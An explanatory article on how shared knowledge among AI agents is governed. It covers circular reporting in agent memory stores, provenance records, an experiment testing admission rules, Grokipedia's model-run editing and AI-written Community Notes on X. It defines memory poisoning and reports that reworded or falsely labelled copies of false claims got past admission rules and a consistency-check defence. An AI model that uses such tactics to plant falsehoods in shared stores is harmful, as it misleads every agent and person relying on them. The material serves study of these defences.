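# Epistemic governance of AI ecosystems: who decides what shared knowledge is trusted, and what provenance and audit trails add

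## Shared knowledge among AI agents and what governing it involves

Epistemic governance means the rules and institutions that determine which claims people admit to a shared body of knowledge, believe, dispute and withdraw. Scientific journals, courts, newspapers and Wikipedia all have such rules. AI agents now keep shared records of what they find, and they have run into the same problem as these institutions. One agent records a false claim, and many others use it as a premise.

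An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools, memory or other agents. For instance, to move a company's files to a new storage service, an agent may search the web for the service's rules, write a script, run it, read the error message and try again. A shared store is any body of recorded claims that more than one agent can read or write, such as a knowledge base, a team memory or an encyclopedia. In MetaGPT, a framework for teams of agents, the agents post messages to a common pool that has no audit and no way to delete or revoke anything, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). Newer designs add rules on who may read or write which field.

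Agents share knowledge to save work. One agent reads the manual, and the rest read its notes. People also rely on the testimony of others, because nobody has time to master every subject. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect more and more of that testimony to pass through AI agents. The drawback is that anyone who relies on the notes also inherits the note-taker's mistakes.

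### How one mistake becomes three reports

Suppose a storage service accepts files of up to 50 MB, but a typo on a help page gives the limit as 500 MB. Agent A reads the page and records the 500 MB limit in its team's store. Agent B, which is writing an export script, reads A's summary and adds a note that exports under half a gigabyte need no splitting. Agent C, which is drafting instructions for customers, reads the same summary and records a maximum file size of 500 MB. A week later, A returns to the store for another task, finds the entries by B and C, and notes that two other agents have confirmed the limit.

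Nobody uploaded a file or meant any harm. If an attacker had put up the page on purpose, this would be memory poisoning, which means planting false or manipulative content in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour.

Bayes' rule, in the form that works with odds, puts a figure on A's mistake:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})}$$

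The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and each report is four times more likely if the claim is true. If three agents each consult a different source, with independent errors, their reports multiply the odds by four three times, giving 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

Once A's summary was in the store, B and C would have repeated it just as readily whether it was true or false, so each of their entries has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the summary is true are therefore 4 × 1 × 1, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. A reader who treats the three entries as independent reports puts the chance of error at 1 in 65, but it is 1 in 5, thirteen times as high.

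From a more sceptical start the miscount can reverse the verdict. If the odds begin at 1 to 9, three independent reports raise the claim to about 88%, while three copies of one report leave it at 31%, still more likely false than true. There are cases in between as well. If B and C sometimes tried an upload before writing, so that each would repeat a true summary nine times in ten and a false one six times in ten, each entry would carry a ratio of 1.5, and from even odds the total would be 9 to 1, or 90%. What matters is how much each writer checked for itself. (Agents can also go wrong together without copying, because they share a model or its training data.)

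Journalists and intelligence analysts call this pattern circular reporting. On Wikipedia it is called citogenesis, after the xkcd web comic *Citogenesis*. In the comic, someone writes on Wikipedia that Steven Chu, the future US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key in a college project. A rushed writer repeats the claim in an article. Readers flag the claim on Wikipedia, an editor finds the article and cites it, and more careful writers then have a real source to point to.

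Scientists also repeat figures that lack support. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced the citations for two familiar figures across 3,693 documents. The figures are that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for them contained original data. About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, ended either in a document that gives the number without data or a source, or in one that does not contain the number at all. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, which is not in the report. In 9% of the paths, a hedged claim lost its qualifier, so that "up to 40%" became "40%".

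Poorly sourced figures can still be roughly right. Puy and colleagues recalculated these two from the available data and models. The irrigated share of wheat and maize came out between 18 and 50%, and was below 40% in four fifths of the simulations. The water share ranged from 45 to 90%, with the central 95% of results between 70 and 85%, so the 70% figure may if anything be too low.

Citation chains can also leave out work that questions a claim. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a medical review of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs, maps the citations among 51 follow-up studies. Supporters of the operation cited one another in what the review calls a "frenzy", while an article that questioned whether the operation works received two citations.

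Chatbots have already joined such a loop. In early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The preprints thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one said that the paper was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all describing bixonimania as real. Human scientists then cited the preprints, and according to Futurism some did so in peer-reviewed work. A doctor who read about the disease in both a chatbot's answer and a journal would have seen two reports that came from the same hoax.

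*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which six agents worked for six rounds over a shared store that logged every read and write. The experimenters wrote all the source material as fiction, so they knew which claims were false and which sources copied which. Afterwards another instance of the agents' model, called the consumer, answered a question using only the store. The experimenters repeated this with Claude Opus 5 and three smaller open models. When the store held one false claim and nothing against it, the consumer asserted the falsehood in 97 to 99% of trials, depending on the model. This is close to a worst case because the consumer had no other source to consult, but many working agents are in much the same position.

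Another result from Li and colleagues limits what the story of A, B and C can prove. When they stopped the agents from reading the store, Claude's agents proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their contributions had depended on reading it. But the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. In a store that accepts everything, restatement added agreement to falsehoods that had come from outside and created almost no new ones. Li and colleagues did not test whether the extra agreement helps a falsehood pass rules that count supporters.

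### Tracing a claim back

Provenance is the record of a claim's source, its writer, and the steps and earlier claims that went into it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a general vocabulary for such records, called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes three kinds of thing. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a web page, a dataset or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. Agents can be people, organisations or running software, so in PROV's terms the company that operates agent B is an agent too.

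PROV also names the links between these things. The important link for false confirmation is derivation, which connects an entity to an earlier one that it was transformed, updated or built from. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger named Betty suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the records from the article to the chart, from the chart to a table of figures grouped by region, and from the table to a government dataset and a list of regions. She finds that someone named Derek did the grouping and drew the chart on behalf of a firm called Chart Generators Inc. Betty now knows where to look and whom to ask, but not yet whether the chart is wrong.

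The file limit makes a short derivation chain, a linked sequence of records from a claim back to its original sources. PROV's arrows point from the later thing to the earlier:

```
A's later note ("confirmed") --> B's entry --> A's summary --> help page
A's later note ("confirmed") --> C's entry --> A's summary --> help page
```

Both lines end at the same page, so A has one report, not three. A simple program could find this by following the arrows backward, if someone recorded them.

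That proviso is hard to meet. W3C points out that using something does not prove that the result was derived from it. A painter, for example, may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. A log can establish that C opened A's summary just before it wrote its own entry, but not whether C took the number from that summary or from the service's manual. Li and colleagues had this problem. Their log recorded every read, but only an agent's own declaration could reveal which stored claim it was restating, and the agents that ran on the open model Qwen never declared any. PROV offers a partial remedy by letting provenance records have their own provenance. It treats a set of statements about origins as an entity with an author and a date, so a reader can ask who vouches for it.

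Provenance is easily confused with audit trails, truth and trust. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who read, wrote, changed or relied on what, kept so that others can check it later. If an agent D reads C's entry on Tuesday and schedules a transfer of 300 MB files, D belongs in the audit trail, even though it has added nothing to the store and appears in no claim's provenance. Whether the claim is true depends on the storage service, which will reject those files whatever the store contains. A false claim traced perfectly to a mistaken page is still false. Trust is the readiness to act on a claim without checking it, and D's trust in C's entry was misplaced.

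Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a failure, correct it and, where the law requires it, pay for the damage. The closest concept in PROV is delegation, in which the party that hands over a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. But PROV only records responsibility. If a record attributes an entry to agent C, a customer whose upload failed has nobody to contact unless the record also names the company behind C and that company accepts that it is accountable.

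### Five decisions

Even with good records, a shared store needs someone to decide which claims to admit, how much weight to give them, how to handle disputes, when to retire a claim, and how to correct whatever others have built on it. If nobody decides, the software follows its default settings, which usually means admitting everything and keeping it.

Each admission rule that Li and colleagues tested could admit a claim, ask for more evidence, leave the claim in the writer's private notes, or abstain. Rules that discounted near-identical copies and looked for independent support admitted a larger share of false claims (12 to 31%, depending on the model) than of true ones (5 to 13%). A-MemGuard, a published defence, uses a consistency check, which in this test compared each claim with its cited sources and with related entries. It blocked 18% of false claims on one model and 1% or fewer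 on the others, because the cited sources did support them. A's summary would easily pass such a check, since the help page does give 500 MB.

A system may weigh a claim by the number of its supporters, the kind of source, or the contributor's reputation, a score computed from past conduct. Counting supporters is only as reliable as the detection of copies. In the experiment, the rules that merged near-identical text stopped every verbatim copy, but when the experimenters reworded the copy, the consumer adopted the falsehood in 65 to 72% of runs. Judging by the kind of source worked much better overall, and a rule that admitted only fresh, uncontradicted claims from authoritative sources held false adoption to between 6 and 9%. But when the experimenters labelled a reworded copy as a document from an official register, adoption of that falsehood under the same rule rose from zero to 70%.

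In their most telling test, Li and colleagues gave an ideal rule the true record of who had copied whom. The rule rejected every copy, but it admitted independently supported false claims in 95% of runs and independently supported true claims in 90%. Perfect knowledge of where claims came from eliminated false confirmation but did not help separate true claims from false ones that had two independent sources.

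When two entries conflict, the people in charge of a store can delete one, rank them, or leave both visible. Some evidence supports leaving both visible. When one true entry appeared beside one false one, the agent reading them gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 trials and named both values in another 46. With three or more false entries against one true one, the share of purely false answers went back up to 42%. All these trials used one type of scenario, in which an authoritative confirmation arrived two rounds after the conflict, and results may be worse without that confirmation.

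Claims also go out of date. If the storage service raises its limit next spring, a correct entry of 50 MB will become false even though no one has edited it. Supersession marks the old claim as replaced by a new one and keeps the old one on record, so a person can still find out what an agent had reason to believe before the change. This works only if someone notices that the claim is out of date. Puy and colleagues found that Aquastat, the United Nations database that authors cite most often for the irrigation figures, has carried forward its values for irrigated grain since 1995 without updating them.

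Correcting shared knowledge is hard because retracting a claim means withdrawing it from use, ideally together with whatever others derived from it. Suppose an engineer uploads a 60 MB file, sees it fail and deletes A's summary. B's script, C's instructions to customers and A's note about confirmation still rely on the 500 MB figure. Following the derivation chain forwards gives a list of things to recheck, and the audit trail adds D's transfer. Somebody must then go through the list, because an entry derived from a false one may since have gained good evidence of its own. *Always-On Agents* treats how to spread deletions to every derived copy as an open problem and notes that work on shared memory rarely evaluates it. Similarly, the preprint server has taken down both papers on bixonimania, but that alone does not change the articles that cite them.

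In one system a company's engineers make these decisions, in another volunteers do or the agents vote, and sometimes a court decides after the damage is done. The first questions about any shared store are therefore who decides what its readers may trust, and what record those people or agents have when they decide. Another is what has been measured, since a store can have a complete log and still have a high error rate. It also matters who is responsible when D's transfer fails because of a number that nobody checked.

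## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia edited by one company's model

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia in which Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), writes articles, checks them and decides which changes to accept. The company launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, as an alternative to Wikipedia, where volunteers do this work in public. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the landing page listed over 6 million articles by August 2026.

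Musk first announced Grokipedia in reply to a September 2025 post by the investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump (Observador, *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia*, 2025). Sacks called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and wrote that left-wing activists maintain its biographies and fight reasonable corrections. He added that the bias spreads because Google ranks Wikipedia highly and AI companies train models on it.

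### How Grok writes and changes an article

According to Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, Musk said that Grok started with a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, altered them and added material from elsewhere on the web. As of February 2026, the company had not published a description of how the platform works or its guidelines for reviewing corrections.

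Grokipedia articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok". Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked two entries about himself for *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). He found 32 errors in the 5,600-word article on his career. Only seven were outright inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won. The other entry includes 19 years in minor league baseball, because Grok merged him with a player and coach of the same name who died in 2002.

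A check by the same model that wrote an article is weak evidence that the article is right. If Grok confused two men named Bill Adair while writing, it may well confuse them again while checking, since it has the same training and probably searches the same web pages. Mistakes that judges share for reasons like these are called correlated errors. Where they occur, the checker's approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the entries by agents B and C in the file-limit example.

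Readers cannot edit an article directly. According to *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, they highlight a passage, click "Suggest Edit" and summarise the change, and they can also add new wording and sources. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion, whose status changes from "in review" to "approved" or "rejected". Approved suggestions are finally marked "implemented". Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes, according to Tow Center for Digital Journalism data.

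Grok also proposes changes. DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of all edit requests. The company's software therefore made more than half of the requests and also decided whether to accept them.

### A log that changed after the fact

The log is outsiders' only substantial view of these decisions, and some of its past entries have changed. Grokipedia seems to have gone through a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026. The log ties each suggestion to a highlighted piece of text, and once that text had changed, the software relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, with the note "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive lists ten approved suggestions from launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live page showed nine of them as rejected, although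 their content appears to be in the article.

DiResta and Robertson could see this only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy of the earlier log. A reader who saw only the live page would have concluded that Grok had rejected corrections that it had in fact made.

Grok then stopped ruling on suggestions. On the ChatGPT entry, it approved 12 on 24 April and ruled on none that came later. As a test, DiResta and Robertson submitted the news that SpaceX had gone public in June, and their suggestion joined identical ones that had been waiting for weeks. By August, their sample had a backlog of 13,002 suggestions. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April to check whether the company was still editing articles out of public view, and found no changes to the body text.

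Editing resumed in late September. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* describes a test by The Verge in which Grok accepted a suggestion to add a release date to a video game's entry. Grok was also rechecking the references of many articles, though it had last checked the Honolulu entry about seven months earlier. Version 0.3 followed on 30 September with a redesigned page of live edits, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026). Neither report includes an explanation from the company for the five-month gap. Adair published his count of 32 errors a month after the restart.

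### The same steps on Wikipedia

Suppose Adair wants to correct his height, which the baseball entry gives as 6 feet instead of 5 feet 8 inches. On Grokipedia, he files a suggestion and waits for Grok to review it. On Wikipedia, the conflict-of-interest policy would keep him from editing his own biography, so he would post a request on the article's talk page and cite a published source. Any volunteer could then make the change, and any other could undo it. The revision history would keep every version, along with the time and the account that saved it.

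Wikipedia's rules on sourcing are public. Its Verifiability policy requires that readers be able to trace information to reliable, published sources. Its No Original Research policy bars editors from adding their own unpublished analysis, and a guideline explains how to judge whether a source is reliable. Editors have argued about some outlets so often that they keep a list of the outcomes, called Perennial Sources, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted".

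Wikipedia's list of source ratings covers only 880 web domains, and editors do not enforce it strictly. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that more than one in five of the Wikipedia articles it examined cite a source rated generally unreliable on the list. Editors have since classed Grokipedia as "deprecated", partly because so much of it comes from Wikipedia that citing it could lead to citogenesis, where Wikipedia's own claims are cited back as support for themselves.

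When Wikipedia's volunteer editors disagree about an article, they argue on its talk page and can ask a wider group of editors to comment. The Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers, makes the final decisions on conduct and can ban a person who harasses other editors or keeps reverting their work. Neither the committee nor anyone else on Wikipedia has the job of deciding which version of an article is true, so a dispute over content ends when the editors reach a rough consensus or one side gives up.

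Bots made about 16% of edits to the English Wikipedia by 2009, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), but they mostly do narrow jobs such as undoing vandalism, under rules that people set. Wikipedia is stricter about prose from language models. DiResta and Robertson write that it "blocks AI submissions", and since August 2025 administrators have been able to immediately delete a page that shows clear signs of unreviewed chatbot output, such as references that do not exist. Adair reports that editors are still debating how and when to use AI.

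Wikidata, a sister project that stores facts in a form programs can read, attaches sources to single claims instead of whole passages. A statement about Honolulu might consist of the property "population", a number, the date it applies to, and a reference to a census. Conflicting statements can both remain, and editors can rank one as preferred and another as deprecated, which works much like supersession. The references are a weakness because some statements have none, and for others the reference is only a note that a program imported the value from Wikipedia.

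### How much Grokipedia copies, and from whom

Between 28 and 30 October 2025, Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the launch version, and matched them by title with Wikipedia's. (Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a service connected with Wikipedia, and declares that the study was independent of it.) They cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model then turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two passages with vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

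$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way. 56% of the articles had a footer attributing their content to Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals. The rest averaged 0.77. A close paraphrase also scores high, so these scores don't measure the share of copied words.

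Grokipedia's entry on the Mejia power station in India copied the opening of Wikipedia's entry word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996", but carried no Wikipedia notice. Only about 1 in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A reader who finds the same fact in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source, and couldn't tell this from the citations.

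Later versions of Grokipedia seem to rely less on Wikipedia's wording. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that Mohammadi and Yasseri compared matched entries and found that about a third closely resemble Wikipedia's, while the rest are substantially rewritten.

In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the kinds of sources each encyclopedia cites. They collected 1,000 matched pairs of articles, drawn from the most heavily revised on English Wikipedia, with nearly 600,000 citations. A language model sorted the citations into eight types, and a second model agreed with it on 81.8% of a test sample. Where the two models disagreed, human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time, so the finer distinctions, such as between news and opinion, are unreliable.

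| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Articles with a "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Citations to news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
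| Citations to academic work | 26.6% | about 10% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |

The figure for blacklisted sources is partly due to Grokipedia's articles being much longer than Wikipedia's, which gives each one more chances to include a bad source. The share of Grokipedia's citations that go to blacklisted sources is still nearly four times Wikipedia's, but it is only about 0.1%.

Wikipedia's own editors wrote the ratings, which could also bias the comparison against Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the test with reliability scores that other researchers had built from expert ratings of news sites, and the result was similar. Domains with very low scores had three times the share on Grokipedia that they had on Wikipedia. They included the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, with 42 citations on Grokipedia, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, with 34, neither of which Wikipedia cites.

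The two studies seem to contradict each other on scholarly sources, and much of the difference probably comes from how they counted citations. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted web addresses and found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains, but only two among Wikipedia's. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the newer sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified these by the book itself, which was most often scholarly, and also counted books without links. The studies also covered different articles and dates.

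Some Grokipedia articles now cite Grokipedia itself, which adds a reference but no evidence. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted 269 such citations in 29 of the 1,000 articles they examined. They found none in 69 articles from November 2025, but the practice may not be new. Even if the same share of articles had cited Grokipedia then, there is about a one in eight chance that a sample of 69 would include none of them.

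None of this measures how often either encyclopedia is wrong. A think tank's report may be more accurate than a journal article. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also did not check whether each source supports the sentence that cites it.

### The case for each side

Grokipedia's supporters can point to its speed. Before the freeze, Grok approved or implemented 76.5% of factual suggestions, usually within minutes. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* reports that Nuseir Yassin, who makes the Nas Daily videos, found a 10,000-word article about his career on the site. He judged it 95% accurate, although it said he was divorced when he had never married. He still praised the site's design, contrasting it with "begging an anonymous editor" for a correction.

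Grokipedia's coverage is another advantage. Adair would give Grok's prose a D, but he credits it with finding details in obscure online sources and adding context that Wikipedia often lacks. His own Wikipedia article has no errors in its 700 words, but it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work.

The complaint about editors' bias has some basis as well. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite research documenting undisclosed paid editing, geographic and linguistic imbalances, and gender gaps both among Wikipedia's editors and in how articles portray women. The demand for published sources also favours people and places that publishers already cover. Volunteers also miss false claims. In 2005 an anonymous editor falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and the claim stayed up for about four months.

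A model may not escape this kind of bias. Someone at the company writes its instructions and decides where it may look for sources, and outsiders can't see those choices. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that Grokipedia's rewritten articles on religion, history, and literature and art cite news outlets further to the right than Wikipedia's do. Franziska Heine, who directs Wikimedia Germany and so represents a competitor, told Espinosa Wang that Grokipedia is full of prejudice. The evidence on sources is stronger than her opinion, and it suggests that Grokipedia has changed the slant more than removed it.

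In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta says her own Grokipedia entry originally claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this never happened and traces the story to the Twitter Files, a series of reports based on Twitter's internal documents. The false claim was already in circulation, so Grok did not need to invent it.

xAI has answered such criticism mostly with silence or scorn. The Guardian, NBC News and The Atlantic all received the same automated reply to their questions, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk was more modest about the product in November 2025, when he said it had "a long way to go" before he would rename it Encyclopedia Galactica.

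The best argument for Wikipedia is that readers can find its mistakes and correct or dispute them. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to which openness "renders bias visible and contestable through edits, disputes, and deliberation". A reader who suspects an article of bias can see who added a sentence, who objected and what reasons they gave. In the Seigenthaler case, the record did not prevent the falsehood, but a critic used it to trace the edit to a computer at a delivery company in Nashville. A public record helps only if people check it, and those who check it most often may have an agenda.

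Grokipedia has that problem too, since 13 people made 42.6% of the human suggestions that DiResta and Robertson counted. It also lost its advantage in speed during the freeze, whether the company had lost interest or something else was the cause. For five months, a person with a false biography could file a correction, but no human or machine would read it. On the evidence so far, Wikipedia has the stronger claim to trust on contested subjects, while Grokipedia is useful for leads that a reader then checks.

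### Grokipedia in other systems' answers

Other AI systems sometimes cite Grokipedia directly instead of using it only to find other sources. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited it. The Verge found the same month that Google's AI products, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity used it too, mainly for obscure or highly specific questions. In March 2026, the web analytics firm Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

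The small total understates the risk, because false claims are least likely to be contradicted on obscure questions. A chatbot that looks up a minor official and finds only a Grokipedia page is in much the same position as the consumer in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Even if the chatbot cites the page correctly, the reader can see where the claim came from but has no second source to check it against.

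Because of the freeze, a chatbot that drew on Grokipedia in July was using text from April, and the page did not show that corrections had stopped. Later corrections on Grokipedia would not change the answers people had already read, or a model that had already trained on the old text.

Sacks had raised the same worry about Wikipedia, and he was right that its contents spread into AI models. Wikipedia supplied about 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Grok's training data is undisclosed, but Grokipedia began as a reworking of Wikipedia, so errors can pass from Wikipedia's volunteers to Grok and then to other companies' chatbots.

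The rivalry may also have brought Wikipedia more scrutiny. Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which Leung and Strumpf found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart afterwards received more views and human edits. Editing increased more where the two entries differed more.

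## Community Notes, where AI drafts and human raters decide

Community Notes is the social network X's fact-checking programme. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes to decide which ones the public sees. The programme began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar ones. Grok, which writes Grokipedia's articles and decides which changes to accept, now also writes many of the notes on X, but it cannot rate them.

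### How a note reaches the public

Suppose a post claims that a storm has just closed an airport, but the attached photo is five years old. A contributor proposes a note that gives the photo's real date. X limits notes to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's software turns their ratings into a status. If the status is "Currently Rated Helpful", everyone who sees the post also sees the note. Notes that raters reject become "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and the rest stay at "Needs More Ratings".

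Under majority rule, the larger political camp could approve the notes it liked and bury the others. X's scoring model tries to prevent this by estimating how much of each rating comes from the rater's viewpoint. The central formula appears in a proposal by university researchers and three members of the Community Notes team, Li, De and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*:

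$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the rating the model predicts rater *u* will give note *n*, where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The overall mean, $\mu$, reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater term, $i_u$, reflects how generous this rater is. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint factor, $f_u$ or $f_n$. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note term, $i_n$, is the part of the note's appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint. X shows the note if this term is high enough.

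The software estimates the values that best predict all the ratings. It isn't given raters' political leanings, but the rater factor lines up closely with them, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Negative values correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, all raters are equally generous ($i_u=0$), the overall mean is 0.3, and a note appears only if its term is above 0.4.

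| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 90, all say helpful | 10, of whom 8 say helpful |
| Right-leaning raters | 10, all say not helpful | 10, of whom 8 say helpful |
| Share who say helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result | stays hidden | appears |

Note A's average rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so $0.3+i_n-f_n=1$ and $0.3+i_n+f_n=0$. Adding the two equations gives a note term $i_n$ of 0.2. Note B's average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so its viewpoint factor $f_n$ is zero and its note term is 0.5. A has 90 supporters and B has 16, but B has the higher note term because each camp counts for half here, however many of its members vote.

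The real model also pulls every note term towards zero, and the pull matters more when a note has few ratings. If the pull counted as much as four extra ratings, B's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.5 × 20/24, or about 0.42, still high enough for B to appear. With ten ratings in the same proportions, the score would fall to 0.36 and B would stay hidden. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team.

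### How AI writers get in

X announced on 1 July 2025 that anyone could build an AI writer for Community Notes. Its slogan, as quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." The first AI writer began operating that September.

Li, De and colleagues argue that people should rate the notes because public trust in a note depends much more on who evaluated it than on who drafted it. If a model also did the rating, Community Notes could become another form of top-down fact-checking, which large parts of the public distrust. They also want to use the ratings to train models to write better notes.

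A new AI writer first submits practice notes, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model, ClaimOpinion, estimates whether raters would find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters have approved, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. By summer 2026, 65 accounts had started this process and 32 of them had published a note for rating.

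After that, ratings control how much the writer can publish. X calculates a hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{helpful}-\text{not helpful}}{\text{all notes, including those without a verdict}}$$

A writer with 14 helpful notes, 4 rejected ones and 82 without a verdict has a hit rate of 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. At 20% the limit is 500. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten notes to get a verdict, it drops to two a day. (The main calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't suffer for choosing posts that few people see.)

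AI writers are also limited to lists of posts that users have flagged, either with a formal request for a note or with a reply such as "@grok is this true?". They can propose notes and delete their own, and the more successful ones can see ratings as they come in. Raters see the AI writers' notes labeled as AI-generated.

The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. It uses the same public interface and quotas as outsiders' bots. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data then research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After a note is submitted, a deletion model checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw it after as few as three ratings.

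In June 2026, the largest list held about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. Human raters decided which submitted notes appeared, but models had already made most of the decisions about which notes the raters could judge.

### What the AI writers have changed

The AI share of visible notes rose within months. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported a Tow Center analysis in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. By June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%, by the company's own count.

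Miller and colleagues report that the total number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no proposed note from a person and 30% had none from an AI writer, so people and AI writers often covered different posts.

Researchers disagree about whether raters prefer AI notes, partly because their studies compare different things. The main figures come from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of seven months of public data; Li and Bakker's test of an AI writer they built; and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* by De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026).

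| Study | Period | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
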